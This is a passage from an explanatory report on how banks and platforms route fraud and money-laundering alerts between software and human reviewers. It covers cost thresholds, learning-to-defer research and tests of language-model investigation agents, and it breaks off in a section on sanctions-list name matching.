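# Generative AI and Human Review in Risk Investigations

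## What is a risk investigation, and who does what in it?

In a risk investigation, an organisation finds out whether a warning about an account, a payment or a user points to real abuse, and decides what to do about it. Banks and payment firms investigate possible fraud and money laundering, online platforms investigate scams and banned content, and public agencies investigate false claims for benefits. The warning, called an alert, is a signal from a rule or a statistical model that something may need a closer look. When someone opens an alert for investigation, alone or with related alerts, it becomes a case. Every alert or case ends in a disposition, which is a decision to close it, keep watching, escalate it to someone with more authority or expertise, report it to the authorities, or restrict the account.

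Bank investigations are the best documented because the law sets out much of what happens in them. In the United States, the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 (BSA) requires financial firms to send a confidential suspicious activity report (SAR) to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the Treasury, when they suspect certain crimes. Firms filed 4.7 million of these reports in fiscal year 2024, about 12,870 a day, according to the ABA Banking Journal. Ten of the 12,148 firms that filed in 2019 submitted nearly half of that year's reports, according to FinCEN's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Proposed Renewal; Comment Request* (2020).

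### One alert from start to finish

Suppose a small phone repair shop has deposited about $9,000 a month for years, mostly from card payments. Then, over three weeks, its owner deposits forty money orders (prepaid paper payments that people can buy with cash) totaling $26,000. The buyers live in a dozen states, and the bank can find no earlier dealings between them and the shop. Most of the money leaves by wire within days. The owner may be collecting money for a fraud ring, or he may have started selling refurbished phones by mail to people without bank cards.

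Detection comes first. A rule is a fixed condition that people write in advance, such as "flag any small business that pays in more than $10,000 of money orders in 15 days". *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, part of the examiners' manual from the FFIEC, the joint council of US banking regulators, distinguishes such rules from adaptive systems, which compare an account with its own past or with similar customers. A classifier is a model that gives each alert or transaction a risk score, typically after training on past cases. Rules are easy to explain, but *AI Application in Anti-Money Laundering for Sustainable and Transparent Financial Systems* (Nie, Liu and Wang, 2025) recounts that criminals soon learned to evade them by keeping transactions just below the limits. Comparing an account with its own past can also mislead. The FFIEC's example is a check-cashing business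 that has always deposited large sums of cash, although such businesses normally withdraw cash to pay their customers. Staff can also raise suspicions without software, as when a teller notices the stack of money orders.

The next step is triage, the quick decision whether an alert deserves a case. A reviewer, meaning anyone who examines an alert or case, whatever their job title, may do this in a few minutes. Some banks let software do part of it. *The third era of alert adjudication*, an article Chartis Research co-wrote with the vendor Silent Eight, covers scoring systems that suppress alerts below a threshold, the score at which the treatment of a case changes. Closing an alert this way without a person looking at it is automatic closure. Chartis warns that a score which averages many data points can hide one serious red flag. The shop's years of ordinary card payments could hide three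 weeks of strange money orders in this way.

If the alert is not dismissed, someone gathers evidence from the account history, what the bank learned about the owner when he opened the account, press reports and commercial databases. The FFIEC advises banks that sell money orders to look back over 30, 60 or 90 days for recurring buyers and payees and for consecutive serial numbers. A bank that receives money orders can look for the same patterns. Consecutive serial numbers would be suspicious, for example, on money orders from forty strangers in a dozen states.

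Generative AI mostly enters at this stage. A language model is a system that reads and writes text. It can use the records it receives to build a timeline of the forty deposits and flag that the owner described the business as walk-in repairs. An investigation agent is a language model that also chooses and runs its own queries before it reports, so it affects what goes into the file as well as how the file is written. For example, it might find the same return address on six of the envelopes, search for that address across other accounts, and then check whether the shop has a website that sells phones.

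Someone then has to assess the evidence against the legal test and decide whether to file a report, a decision the FFIEC calls "an inherently subjective judgment". The bank does not have to prove a crime or even name one with confidence, which is law enforcement's job. For transactions totalling $5,000 or more, the bank must report when it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect, among other things, that the activity is out of character for the customer and it can find no reasonable explanation after examining the facts. Invoices and postage receipts that match the forty buyers would be such an explanation. Small amounts alone do not determine whether a report is required. Structuring, for example, means splitting cash transactions to stay under the $10,000 limit for a routine currency report. NYU's *The Federal Financial Institution Regulators’ New Guidance on Filing Suspicious Activity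 Reports* (2025) explains that, under the regulators' October 2025 guidance, a firm must report possible structuring only if it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that the purpose is evasion.

For that reason the manual emphasizes who makes the decision. The investigator passes the file to a final decision maker, a person or committee with authority to settle the disposition. Passing on a case with its evidence is called a handoff, and a handoff to someone with more authority or expertise is an escalation. Suppose the branch manager has known the shopkeeper for years and thinks a report is unnecessary, but the bank's BSA officer, who runs its compliance with the Act, disagrees. In *Who Makes the Final Decision about Filing a SAR?*, Callaway, Kruhm and Castaneda (2021) say that the officer decides.

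The rules on how much of its reasoning a bank must write down are less clear than they used to be. The FFIEC manual tells banks to record the specific reason for filing or not filing, but the October 2025 guidance says they face no requirement or expectation to document a decision not to file. *New SAR guidance*, from the advisory firm Wipfli, objects that regulators have repeatedly penalised banks and ordered them to improve this kind of record. Cautious banks will probably keep documenting their decisions not to file.

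If the officer decides to report, the bank has 30 days to file, or 60 if it cannot identify a suspect. This period runs from when a review concludes that the activity is suspicious, not from the initial alert. The report includes a written narrative, which is the part that language models can draft. In the pipelines that Nie and colleagues review, a person checks the draft before submission. The bank decides separately, by its own standards, whether to restrict or close the account. Police sometimes ask the bank to keep the account open, and the FFIEC advises banks to get such requests in writing.

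The shopkeeper has almost no way to appeal. No one at the bank may tell him that it has reported him, and federal law protects the bank from civil liability both for the report and for not telling him about it. If the bank closes his account, he will notice and can complain, but the bank still cannot tell him about any report. A wrongful report will therefore seldom lead to a complaint, so the bank has to look for its own mistakes.

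### What people do

People can be involved in these decisions in three ways. In the first, a person decides every case. Software may have scored the shop's alert and drafted a summary, but a reviewer must choose the disposition before the case is closed or anything is sent to FinCEN. This counts as manual review only if the reviewer examines the evidence and has the authority to disagree with the system. Someone who approves two hundred summaries a day without opening the records doesn't meet the first condition, and risks automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output without enough checking.

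In the second, a person decides only the cases that score above the threshold or are escalated. Software disposes of the rest, usually by closing them automatically. The shop may go undetected even if the reviewer is excellent, because the reviewer never sees its case.

People in the third role supervise the process without seeing individual cases. They set thresholds, approve changes to the models, and commission audit samples, which are randomly chosen closed cases that reviewers examine again to estimate how many the process got wrong. The FFIEC expects the compliance officer or senior management to approve most changes to a monitoring system, and someone independent to validate it. Supervisors may be tempted to raise a threshold because the team is short-staffed, which would decide thousands of cases without anyone opening them. The FFIEC's examiners look for this, and under its procedures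 the number of alerts should not be "tailored solely to meet existing staffing levels".

In practice, banks mix the three. When FinCEN estimated the cost of reporting in 2020, it assumed that direct supervisors account for 60% of the time spent evaluating cases, clerical staff for 30%, and more senior managers for 10%. The direct supervisors check all or a sample of the filings against the supporting documents. The balance may shift towards reviewing selected cases rather than all of them, because FinCEN (2026) has proposed a rule that would let firms concentrate their resources on higher-risk areas.

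### Where a language model sits

Many banks already use some AI in their investigations. In Chartis Research's *AI in Financial Crime and Compliance* (2025), a survey of 125 banks produced with the vendor Hawk, 75% reported using machine learning in case management and investigations, 35% generative AI and 21% AI agents. These shares must include a lot of experimentation, because 35% of the same banks either used no AI in this area or left individual employees to try it.

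Workflows that use generative AI differ in how much the model can decide before a person reviews the case. Gabani (2026), in *Operational Evidence Gaps for LLMs in Fraud Detection and Trust-and-Safety Workflows*, sorted 32 studies of fraud and content moderation by where the language model is used in the workflow. Nineteen of them fit one of four placements, which differ mainly in this decision authority.

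Ten of the nineteen are bounded automation, in which the language model acts as a classifier or a tightly constrained scoring component. It takes in the shop's transactions and outputs a label or a score. If the bank closes alerts based on that label, the model's output decides the case, so this placement can give the model the most authority of the four, though over a very narrow question. Gabani thinks bounded automation is most plausible for scoring that isn't done live, or for a second look at selected cases.

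In retrieval-grounded support (three studies), other software fetches the relevant records, and the model then explains or summarises them for a reviewer. The model has no authority over the disposition, but it does have influence because the reviewer reads its summary first.

Hybrid escalation, which also covers three studies, is harder to define. A fast component handles routine cases and sends a selected few to either a language model or a person, and the model's authority depends on which. Gabani describes a fraud system in which a detector picks out conversations whose meaning has drifted and a second language model labels them harmless or hostile, so the model gets the hard cases. In a moderation system by Bachar and colleagues, a predictor uses signs of the model's uncertainty to pick the hard cases for a human reviewer, and the model keeps the easy ones. Both count as hybrid escalation,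 so a bank buying such a system can't tell from the term alone which cases the model will handle.

The last three studies are multi-step investigations, in which an agent gathers evidence and hands a structured file to a reviewer. One of them, the FAA Framework for credit-card fraud, took seven steps on average. The agent formally decides nothing, but it has more power than a summariser because a reviewer who receives a tidy file on the shop can't easily tell that the agent never searched for the return address. Three studies are a small base for generalising, and Gabani found little public evidence of how any of the placements perform in live use.

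### Platforms and public benefits

The same stages apply in other settings, but the stakes differ. When a platform misses a scam, other users lose money, and when it acts on a false alarm, a seller or performer may lose income. Its software can remove a post or freeze a payout within seconds, before anyone has looked at the case. The user sees the restriction at once and can usually appeal to the platform, although Gabani looked for research on how such appeals work when a language model assisted the moderation and found none. In public benefits, a miss costs the taxpayer money, and a false alarm can affect a claimant who has no other income. Agencies tend to move more slowly, through a formal decision that the claimant can usually challenge before a tribunal or court. Some stop payments first, so an appeal comes too late to help the claimant pay that month's rent.

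### Ten thousand alerts

The shop's alert is one of many, and the volume and cost of alerts matter as much as the details of any one. Suppose a bank receives 10,000 alerts a month, of which 400 deserve a report, and each alert costs $25 in reviewer time. If people review every alert, the bank spends $250,000 a month, or $625 for each report worth filing.

The base rate is the share of alerts that deserve action, here 4%. The other 9,600 of the 10,000 alerts are false alarms, which flag harmless activity. A miss is a case that deserved action but that the bank closed or never flagged. Laundering that sets off no alert is not counted in the 10,000.

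Accuracy figures are misleading when the base rate is low. A system that closed every alert unread would be right 96% of the time but would miss all 400 alerts that deserve a report. A system that recognises 90% of those alerts and correctly clears 90% of the harmless ones would pass 360 deserving alerts and 960 harmless ones to the reviewer. Only about 27% of the alerts reaching the reviewer would deserve a report, and the system would have wrongly cleared 40 others.

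The invented 4% is close to what large banks have recorded. *Getting to Effectiveness*, a study by the Bank Policy Institute, the banks' trade association, reports that 19 American banks reviewed about 16 million alerts in 2017 and filed over 640,000 reports, or 4%. FinCEN notes that the alerts in that study concern only money laundering, while the reports include fraud, so the true yield of those alerts was probably lower. Some of the filed reports also may not have been warranted. The rate depends on the stage at which it is measured. Of the cases reviewers opened after weeding out the false alarms, 42% led to a report.

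The $25 figure is harder to check. FinCEN allowed 20 minutes at $49 an hour for evaluating a case and 25 minutes at $29 an hour for documenting a decision not to file, which comes to about $28 for a case that ends without a report. A false alarm dismissed without opening a case should cost less. The Bank Policy Institute (2024) surveyed 15 large banks and put the work at 21.41 hours for every report filed. At FinCEN's $49 an hour, that is about $1,050, well above the invented bank's $625. The association has a reason to estimate high, but FinCEN's estimate leaves out monitoring, triage and the assembly of cases because it lacked detailed data on their costs.

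## How does a system choose which cases a person sees?

The invented bank could save much of its $250,000 a month by closing alerts without anyone reading them, but it would also close some of the 400 that deserve a report. To choose sensibly which alerts to close, it needs to know how likely each one is to deserve action and how serious a mistake would be.

### Risk scores and calibration

A classifier's scores rank alerts, and sometimes the ranking is enough. If reviewers have time for 3,000 alerts, the bank can give them the 3,000 with the highest scores without knowing what the scores mean. But to decide whether a particular alert is worth $25 of a reviewer's time, the bank needs the score to be a calibrated probability. A classifier is calibrated if about 4% of the alerts it scores at 4% turn out to deserve action, and the same holds at every other score.

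A classifier can rank alerts well and still be badly calibrated. Doubling every calibrated score, for example, would keep the order the same but make each score twice as high as it should be. To measure calibration, researchers usually sort cases into bands by score, compare the average score in each band with the share of cases that deserved action, and average the gaps. The result is called expected calibration error. In *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024) found average gaps of 1.1 to 4.8 percentage points for classifiers that judge bank account applications. They gave fraud extra weight in the calculation, so the gaps on raw alerts would differ. Still, an error of one percentage point matters a lot when the threshold is below 1%, as it often should be.

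There is little evidence on how well language models are calibrated for risk investigations. None of the 18 fraud and investigation sources in Gabani's survey reported any.

### When is a review worth its cost?

Let p be the chance that an alert deserves action, d the chance that the reviewer notices, C the cost of a miss and c the cost of a review. The bank pays c whatever the reviewer finds. In return, the review prevents a loss of C with probability p × d, so its expected benefit is p × d × C. The bank should therefore review the alert when

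p × d × C > c, which is the same as p > c / (d × C).

With c = $25, d = 0.9 and C = $5,000, the threshold is 25 / 4,500, or about 0.56%, which is one deserving alert in 180. If a miss costs $10,000, the threshold falls to about 0.28%.

These thresholds are far below the invented bank's base rate of 4%. Reviewing an average alert costs $25 and prevents an expected loss of $180, so without a classifier the bank should review everything. Automatic closure pays only if the classifier can find a large group of alerts that are much safer than average. Suppose it sets aside 6,000 alerts, of which 12 (0.2%) deserve a report. Reviewing them would cost $150,000 and prevent about $54,000 in losses, so the bank should close them without review. If a miss cost $20,000, the same reviews would prevent $216,000 in losses, and the bank should do them.

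The rule leaves out the cost of the reviewer's own false alarms. If reviewers wrongly act on 1% of harmless alerts, and each mistake costs $500, reviewing a harmless alert costs another $5 on average. This raises the threshold from 0.56% to about 0.67%.

Payment firms often need a second threshold because they can also block a transaction outright. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (Deng, 2026) analyses a set-up in which software approves payments that score below the lower threshold and blocks those above the upper one, and analysts review the rest.

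### Where the rule breaks down

Bad calibration leads the bank to close alerts it should review. Suppose the classifier gives 1,000 alerts a score of 0.4%, but 1.2% of them deserve action. Reviewing them would cost $25,000 and prevent $54,000 in losses, yet the bank closes them all because 0.4% is below the threshold. Checking scores this low takes a lot of data. If the true rate is 0.5%, a thousand reviewed alerts will contain five deserving ones on average, but could easily contain two or nine by chance.

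Often nobody can estimate C in dollars. A bank knows how much it lost on a stolen card, but much of the harm from money laundering falls on people who have no dealings with the bank. Rare but very costly misses can also raise the average considerably. If one miss in a thousand costs $10 million, it adds $10,000 to the average cost of a miss, which cuts the threshold from 0.56% to about 0.19%.

Any threshold implies a cost for a missed case, even if nobody states it. A bank that closes every case below 2% is treating a miss as costing less than about $1,400. A threshold chosen to limit false alarms also implies a cost. In *FiFAR*, Alves, Sampaio and colleagues (2023) set the threshold at 5.1% so that the classifier would wrongly flag 5% of honest applicants for bank accounts. They then used a formula from the computer scientist Charles Elkan to recover the implied costs. At the best threshold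 t, the cost of a false alarm divided by the cost of a miss equals t / (1 − t), so their threshold implies that a missed fraud is about 19 times as costly as a wrongful rejection.

If the rule selects 4,000 alerts for review but the team can only review 3,000, the bank has to rank them by expected benefit per minute of work. An alert with a 2% chance of a $50,000 loss should come before one with a 10% chance of a $5,000 loss, if both take equally long. The other 1,000 alerts are still worth reviewing, so the bank is losing money by not hiring more reviewers.

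Deadlines make this worse. Banks on Pix, Brazil's instant-payment system, may hold a suspicious transfer for 30 minutes by day or 60 at night. *PixSim* (Zeimarani, Khatib and colleagues, 2026) simulated a review team working under that limit, where payments went through if nobody decided in time. Matching shifts to the daily pattern of alerts cut the share that expired from 52% to 2%, with the same total hours and the same threshold. A fixed rule did better than one that accounted for queue length when the team was full, but lost that advantage when the team was halved. It makes sense that the right threshold depends on how busy the reviewers are, but the simulation rests on many assumptions, including the mix of fraud types, so the sizes of these effects may not carry over to a real bank.

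Finally, offenders adapt. They can do this without seeing the scores, by trying small transactions and watching which accounts stay open. Once a launderer learns that payments of a certain kind never lead to questions, more laundering will take that form, and a score of 0.3% that was accurate last year will be too low. The bank can make adapting harder by reviewing some low-scoring alerts at random. How well language models would perform against offenders who adapt is mostly unknown, because the fraud studies that Gabani surveyed usually left out adversarial testing.

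### Learning to defer

The routing rule uses a single number for d, although reviewers differ. One may know trade invoices and another card fraud, and a whole team may be poor at spotting links among hundreds of accounts. Learning to defer means training a model to send each case to either the classifier or a particular person, depending on which is more likely to get it right.

The idea grew out of rejection learning, which dates back to work by C. K. Chow in the 1950s. In rejection learning, a model passes on the cases it is unsure about, and each pass has the same fixed cost. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, pointed out that the person who receives those cases may be even less reliable on them. A doctor might be worse than the model at recognising melanomas without pigment, for example, in which case the model should decide despite its uncertainty. They therefore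 replaced the fixed cost with the person's own errors. For each training case, the loss is

(1 − s) × (the model's loss) + s × (the person's loss),

where s is 1 if the case goes to the person and 0 if the model decides. Training minimises the total, so the model learns when to pass as well as what to predict. If the person is equally good at every case, the method reduces to rejection learning.

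Madras and colleagues tested this on criminal-justice and health records, using a second model to simulate the person. In one test on reoffending, they flipped the simulated person's decisions on younger defendants 30% of the time. The deferring model learned to refer fewer younger defendants and more older ones to the simulated person. The best combinations were more accurate than either the model or the simulated person alone, even though the simulated person was less accurate overall than the model.

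Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, showed that when all errors count equally, the ideal rule is to defer if the person is at least as likely to be right about the case as the classifier's best guess. If the classifier is 70% sure that the repair shop's money orders are suspicious, and reviewers get 85% of similar cases right, a reviewer should decide. To train a model to follow this rule, they added "defer" to the labels it could choose from. With the earlier method, their model for an image-recognition task learned never to defer. On photographs labelled by ordinary people, their method reached 96.3% accuracy, compared with 95.1% for a rival that modelled the classifier's and the labellers' confidence separately.

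Because so few alerts deserve action, however, the rule that treats all errors as equal would close many that are worth reviewing. If an alert has a 4% chance of deserving action and reviewers are right 90% of the time, the rule would close it. But closing it has an expected cost of $200, while reviewing it costs $25 plus about $20 for the cases the reviewer misses. For a bank to use learning to defer, the method has to weigh errors by their cost.

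### Tests on fraud review

Feedzai, which sells fraud-detection software, has built a public dataset called FiFAR for testing ways to choose which cases a person sees. It starts from a million synthetic bank account applications that resemble a real bank's data. Because no large public record of real analysts' decisions exists, Alves and colleagues simulated 50 analysts whose errors depend on the details of each application. They limited how many cases each analyst could take and compared routing methods in 300 scenarios.

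The simplest method rejected the 5% of applications with the highest scores, gave the next highest to analysts at random until they had no capacity left, and accepted the rest. Two other methods predicted each analyst's errors. One gave each case in turn to the best analyst still available, and the other looked for the best assignment across the whole batch. The table gives the results for batches of 5,000 applications, when analysts could take up to half of each batch and nobody was absent. Each missed fraud adds one point and each wrongful rejection adds about a nineteenth of a point, so lower scores are better. The classifier alone scored 918.

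| Simulated team | Random analyst | Best available analyst, case by case | Best assignment for the batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed | 750 | 776 | 768 |
| Standard | 731 | 757 | 777 |
| Strongly swayed by the classifier's score | 814 | 905 | 784 |
| Relying on few details | 764 | 758 | 737 |
| Biased against older applicants | 712 | 712 | 682 |

People helped in every case, but choosing which analyst reviewed each case helped only when the analysts' errors followed a simple pattern. Random assignment did better with mixed or standard teams. Alves and colleagues suggest that the training data contained too few frauds to show which analysts tend to miss them. Fraud is also rare at real banks, so they could easily have the same problem.

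Feedzai's later method, DeCCaF, did better. It combines a classifier with a single model that predicts the whole team's errors and a program that finds the assignment with the lowest expected cost of errors within everyone's limits. It can be trained on data with only one analyst's decision per case, which is usually all a bank has. Alves and colleagues tested it with teams of nine simulated analysts in six scenarios that differed in the number of alerts and the relative cost of errors. It reduced the cost of errors by 8.4% on average and clearly beat the rival deferral method in five of the six scenarios. In one typical scenario, with the cost of a miss set at 1, the cost of errors per 100 alerts was 4.01 with the classifier alone, 3.5 with random assignment, 3.55 with the rival method and 3.19 with DeCCaF.

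In the sixth scenario, where false alarms were penalized far less than misses, DeCCaF did no better than random assignment. The experiment tested who should get which alert. It doesn't show how much work a bank should automate, because the classifier and each analyst received about a tenth of the alerts, so people always handled roughly 90%.

A system like this might give the best reviewer the hardest cases, which could make that reviewer look worse in a performance assessment. Alves and colleagues suggest giving every reviewer some randomly chosen cases, which would allow fair comparisons and provide new training data.

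The newest research no longer assumes that reviewers stay the same. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026), the penalty for sending a case to a person depends on the length of the queue, and the system learns the right answer only after a review. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) deals with experts who vary over time, and *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) deals with experts whose performance drifts. Another recent method, FALCON, models analysts' fatigue, according to Zeimarani and colleagues. This research matters to a bank with high staff turnover because a model of last year's team may be wrong about the current one.

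### Abstention with a guarantee

A system abstains when it leaves a case to a person instead of deciding it. Conformal methods set a threshold for abstaining that limits the error rate, even if the scores are badly calibrated.

Suppose the bank is willing to close at most 5% of the alerts that warrant a report. It takes 199 past alerts that warranted one, none of which were used to train the classifier, and sorts them by score. It then closes a new alert only if its score is below the tenth lowest of the 199. If the next alert that warrants a report comes from the same pool as the old ones, it is equally likely to land in any of the 200 possible positions in the ranking. Ten of those positions are below the threshold, so the chance that the bank closes it is 10 in 200, or 5%.

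The guarantee does not cover how much work the bank will save. If the scores were random, the threshold would close only about 5% of all alerts, and reviewers would get the rest. The guarantee also holds only on average across deserving alerts, so the miss rate could be 2% for established businesses and 20% for new ones. A 5% miss rate would still mean 20 misses a month among the invented bank's 400 deserving alerts.

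All this assumes exchangeability, which means roughly that old and new cases could swap places without anyone being able to tell. Changes in fraud break this assumption. If a new ring sends money orders through repair shops, and none of the 199 old cases looked like that, nearly all of the ring's alerts may score below the threshold. The bank's own decisions break it too. As Zeimarani and colleagues note, when a bank blocks a payment, it never finds out whether the payment was fraudulent, so blocked payments are missing from the data used to set the next threshold.

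Even with more sophisticated statistics, the bank can't use its data to guarantee a low error rate today without assuming something about how fast fraud changes. Deng imagines two worlds in which the bank has seen exactly the same scores, audits and outcomes so far. The decisions the software is now making alone will all turn out right in one world and all wrong in the other, and the bank can't tell which world it is in.

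Deng proposes making that assumption explicit. The bank estimates an upper limit on the error rate from randomly chosen cases that people have checked, then adds an allowance for the age of that evidence. If the bank tolerates 1% errors, assumes the rate rises by at most 0.1 percentage points a month, and has evidence that is four months old on average, the upper limit must be 0.6% or less before the software may act alone. If the rate could actually rise by 0.3 points a month, the bank has guaranteed only that the error rate is at most 1.8%.

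Deng tested this on two sets of card and online payment data and one set of cryptocurrency data. Assuming that fraud did not change, the software could decide 84%, 67% and 81% of cases, and people had to examine 24%, 46% and 43%. Each pair adds up to more than 100% because people also checked some of the cases that the software had decided. The checks were simulated, and allowing for any change in fraud would reduce the share that the software could decide.

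### Unequal burdens

A classifier is often less certain about groups that are rare in its training data, so sending uncertain cases to a person can treat those groups differently even if nobody intends it. Customers in these groups face more questions and delays if the bank closes the cases the classifier is confident about and investigates the rest, but they may benefit from human review if the confident cases are automatically rejected.

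Mozannar and Sontag tested a system for detecting hateful or offensive language on 24,783 tweets. They measured how much more often it wrongly flagged tweets in African-American English than other tweets. The classifier alone had a gap in false-alarm rates of 0.226. They then added a simulated reviewer with a gap of only 0.03 and sent each tweet to whichever of the two was more confident. The gap for the whole system rose to 0.449. With a reviewer who made more mistakes on tweets not in African-American English, it fell to 0.151. A bank therefore can't establish that its process is fair by testing the classifier and the reviewers separately.

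In the FiFAR tests, the assignment method with the lowest cost was not the fairest. Classifiers trained on this data wrongly reject people aged 50 and over more often than younger people. With the classifier alone, the lower of the two age groups' wrongful rejection rates was about 33% of the higher. Random assignment to a mixed team had the lowest cost but widened the gap slightly, reducing this ratio to 29% or 30%. Finding the best assignment for each batch cost a little more but usually brought the ratio to between 33% and 37%.

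Unequal routing may also be illegal. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) examines UK discrimination law in consumer credit and reoffending risk, and argues that a neutral-looking uncertainty threshold can have discriminatory effects. Hiding uncertain predictions from the decision-maker and showing them with a clear warning both carry legal risks, but the article considers the warning preferable.

### The cases nobody opens

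The bank needs to know the right answers for past cases to calibrate scores, train a deferral model or set a conformal threshold. But it usually learns nothing about an alert that it closed without a person reviewing it. This is called the selective-labels problem, because earlier decisions determine which cases get labels. Victims of card fraud tend to complain, so some labels arrive late, but laundering often has no victim who would contact the bank.

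The gap can make a classifier worse over time. Suppose it gives money orders from repair shops a score of 0.3%, and the bank closes all of those alerts. If the bank leaves them out of the next round of training, the new classifier learns nothing about them. If the bank labels them harmless because nobody reported a problem, the new classifier learns from the old one's misses that such deposits are safe. Either way, the bank's records will show no misses among these deposits, however many there were.

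In Feedzai's tests, the researchers knew which applications were fraudulent because the data was synthetic. Even for cases that a person has reviewed, a bank often has only the reviewer's decision. If it treats that decision as the right answer, every reviewer appears to be right every time, and a deferral model can't learn which reviewers are good at which cases. The bank would need a second opinion or a later outcome to check whether the reviewer was right.

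The direct remedy is to audit a sample of the closed alerts. In Deng's experiments, too few random checks delayed the point at which the software could act alone, while too many used up the time that automation was meant to save. Checking takes time immediately, but the answers may take months. If the invented bank checked 1% of the 6,000 alerts it closed each month, reviewers would read 60 a month. If 0.2% of the closed alerts deserved investigation, reviewers would find one about every eight months.

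## What can generative AI do in an investigation?

Once a bank has chosen which alerts to investigate, language models can help gather the evidence, work out what it supports and write it up. Federal Reserve Financial Services' *Transforming fraud detection with generative AI* presents them as an addition to rules and predictive models because they can also interpret free text, images and audio. However, most public tests use synthetic data, and some used other language models to grade the results.

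### Gathering evidence

The Fraud Investigation Assistant (FIA), which Gabani's survey listed under its earlier name, FAA, investigates credit-card alerts. Shuster, Zloof and colleagues (2025), in *FIA Framework*, split the work among five agents that all run on GPT-5 mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models. An orchestrator plans the investigation, and the other four write code, interpret charts, write the report and give a verdict. The workflow has seven steps:

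1. The orchestrator receives the suspicious transaction and whatever earlier rounds have found.
2. It writes a plan. If the purchase took place 500 miles from the cardholder's home, for example, it may plan to check whether the cardholder often shops that far away.
3. The coding agent writes and runs a program that retrieves the past week's purchases and plots them on a map. If the program fails, the agent gets the error message and tries again.
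4. The vision agent looks for patterns on the map, such as one cluster of purchases near home and another near the suspicious one.
5. The orchestrator decides whether the evidence is sufficient. If it isn't, the process returns to step 1, perhaps to examine both clusters more closely.
6. The report agent lists everything from every round, then writes a shorter report with the evidence it rates as most important.
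7. The detective agent reads the report and classifies the transaction as fraudulent or legitimate.

The first five steps repeat six or seven times in an average case. The analyst gets only the shorter report, so evidence that the agent drops in step 6 is as hard to spot as evidence it never looked for.

Shuster and colleagues tested FIA on two synthetic datasets. Sparkov contains 1.85 million card purchases, about 0.5% of them fraudulent. CCTD, which IBM simulated, contains about 24 million, 0.1% of them fraudulent. The researchers had to delete the word "fraud" from merchant names in Sparkov so that it wouldn't sway the model.

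The researchers measured the results with F1, which is high only when precision and recall are both high. Precision is the share of flagged transactions that are fraudulent, and recall is the share of fraudulent transactions that the system flags. F1 equals 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). They trained an existing fraud detector, set its threshold where F1 was highest, and gave FIA the test transactions that scored closest to that threshold. After 1,500 investigations, or about 0.3% of the test transactions, F1 had risen by 8.7–8.8%. Recall rose from 68.0% to 74.3% on Sparkov and from 68.7% to 79.0% on CCTD.

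So an agent can help by investigating the cases that are hardest for a detector to classify. But F1 doesn't account for the cost of each kind of error. A bank that does will often set its threshold below 1%, where nearly all the borderline alerts are harmless, and the experiment didn't test FIA at such thresholds. FIA also achieved an F1 of 98% to 99% on samples of 500 transactions, but half of those transactions were fraudulent, so the score is a poor guide to how it would perform on ordinary alerts.

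The F1 scores are based on the true labels in the data, but Shuster and colleagues had no fraud expert to rate FIA's evidence and used two other language models, Claude 4.5 Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro, as judges. The judges rated about 72% of the evidence as having a high or very high impact on the level of suspicion, and 65% to 76% of it as new information. They rated all of it as relevant and consistent, which may just reflect lenient scoring. A high impact rating doesn't show that evidence is accurate, since a false claim that six of the repair shop's envelopes had the same return address would also have a high impact. Ratings of the collected evidence also can't measure what the agent failed to collect.

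### Following real money

Researchers can test how well generative AI investigates by using real cases, if they know what there was to find. Ethereum is a public ledger of cryptocurrency transfers, so they can publish its records without exposing a bank's customers. *AMLBench* (Fu, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) covers 24 thefts and other incidents from 2018 to 2025, with 5.05 million transfers in total. In each case, an AI agent starts with an average of 14 known transfers and has to find the others used to launder the money.

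The agent has eight tools. Four retrieve records, such as all the money entering or leaving an account. The other four suggest links between transfers, such as a swap of one currency for another or the splitting of a sum among several accounts. The agent must then verify these links. After at most 50 rounds of queries, it submits a list of transfers, and software compares the list with labels from two earlier studies of these incidents.

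The table shows four of the cases and the average, using OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with one run per case.

| Case | Relevant transfers | Share of these retrieved | Transfers submitted | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vulcan Forged | 1,090 | 100% | 712 | 100% | 65.3% |
| ATO | 51 | 100% | 333 | 15.3% | 100% |
| BadgerDAO | 189 | 100% | 6 | 16.7% | 0.5% |
| Bybit | 199,518 | 2.2% | 2,085 | 94.2% | 1.0% |
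| Average of all 24 | – | 84.7% | – | 80.8% | 59.7% |

The average F1 was 58.3%. The 84.7% that Fu and colleagues quote in their abstract counts every relevant transfer that appeared in a query result, whether or not the agent then reported it, so it is not recall.

In the three largest cases, the agent stopped far too early. Each case had more than 48,000 relevant transfers, and the agent retrieved less than 2.5% of them. In one of these cases, Upbit, it finished after 34 of its 50 rounds. Most of the transfers it submitted were correct, so a reviewer who checked a sample of the 2,085 transfers it submitted for Bybit would find few errors and have no reason to suspect that 99% of the relevant transfers were missing.

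In ATO, the agent found every relevant transfer but mixed them with 282 others that the labels don't connect to the case. The strangest result was in BadgerDAO, where the agent retrieved all 189 relevant transfers but submitted six. Only one of those was correct, and it was the clue the agent had started with.

Agents often leave out evidence they have already retrieved. When Fu and colleagues ran four models on three smaller cases, about 98% of the transfers missing from the final lists had appeared in query results. Some of these omissions are harmless. In one of the 24 main cases, 192 of the 193 relevant transfers that the agent retrieved but didn't submit had a value of zero. In the Bybit case, however, GPT-6 Astra kept 52% of the relevant transfers it retrieved, while three versions of the older GPT-5.6 kept less than 5%. Precision was between 87% and 95% for all four, so it did not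 reflect this difference.

Each case was run only once, so some of the odder results may be bad luck. The thefts were also public knowledge, so GPT-6 Astra may have learned about some of them in training. A bank would face a further problem that the benchmark leaves out, because the wires from the repair shop go to accounts at other banks, whose records the first bank's agent can't query.

### Checking names against sanctions lists

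Another part of gathering evidence is checking whether a customer is on a sanctions list, which names people and organisations that firms may not deal with. Most screening systems use fuzzy matching, which scores how similar two strings are. One method counts the edits needed to turn one string into the other. "Mellat Insurance Company" is eleven edits away from "Mellat Ins. Co.", an abbreviation of the same name, but only five away from "Mellot Insurance Corp.", a different name.

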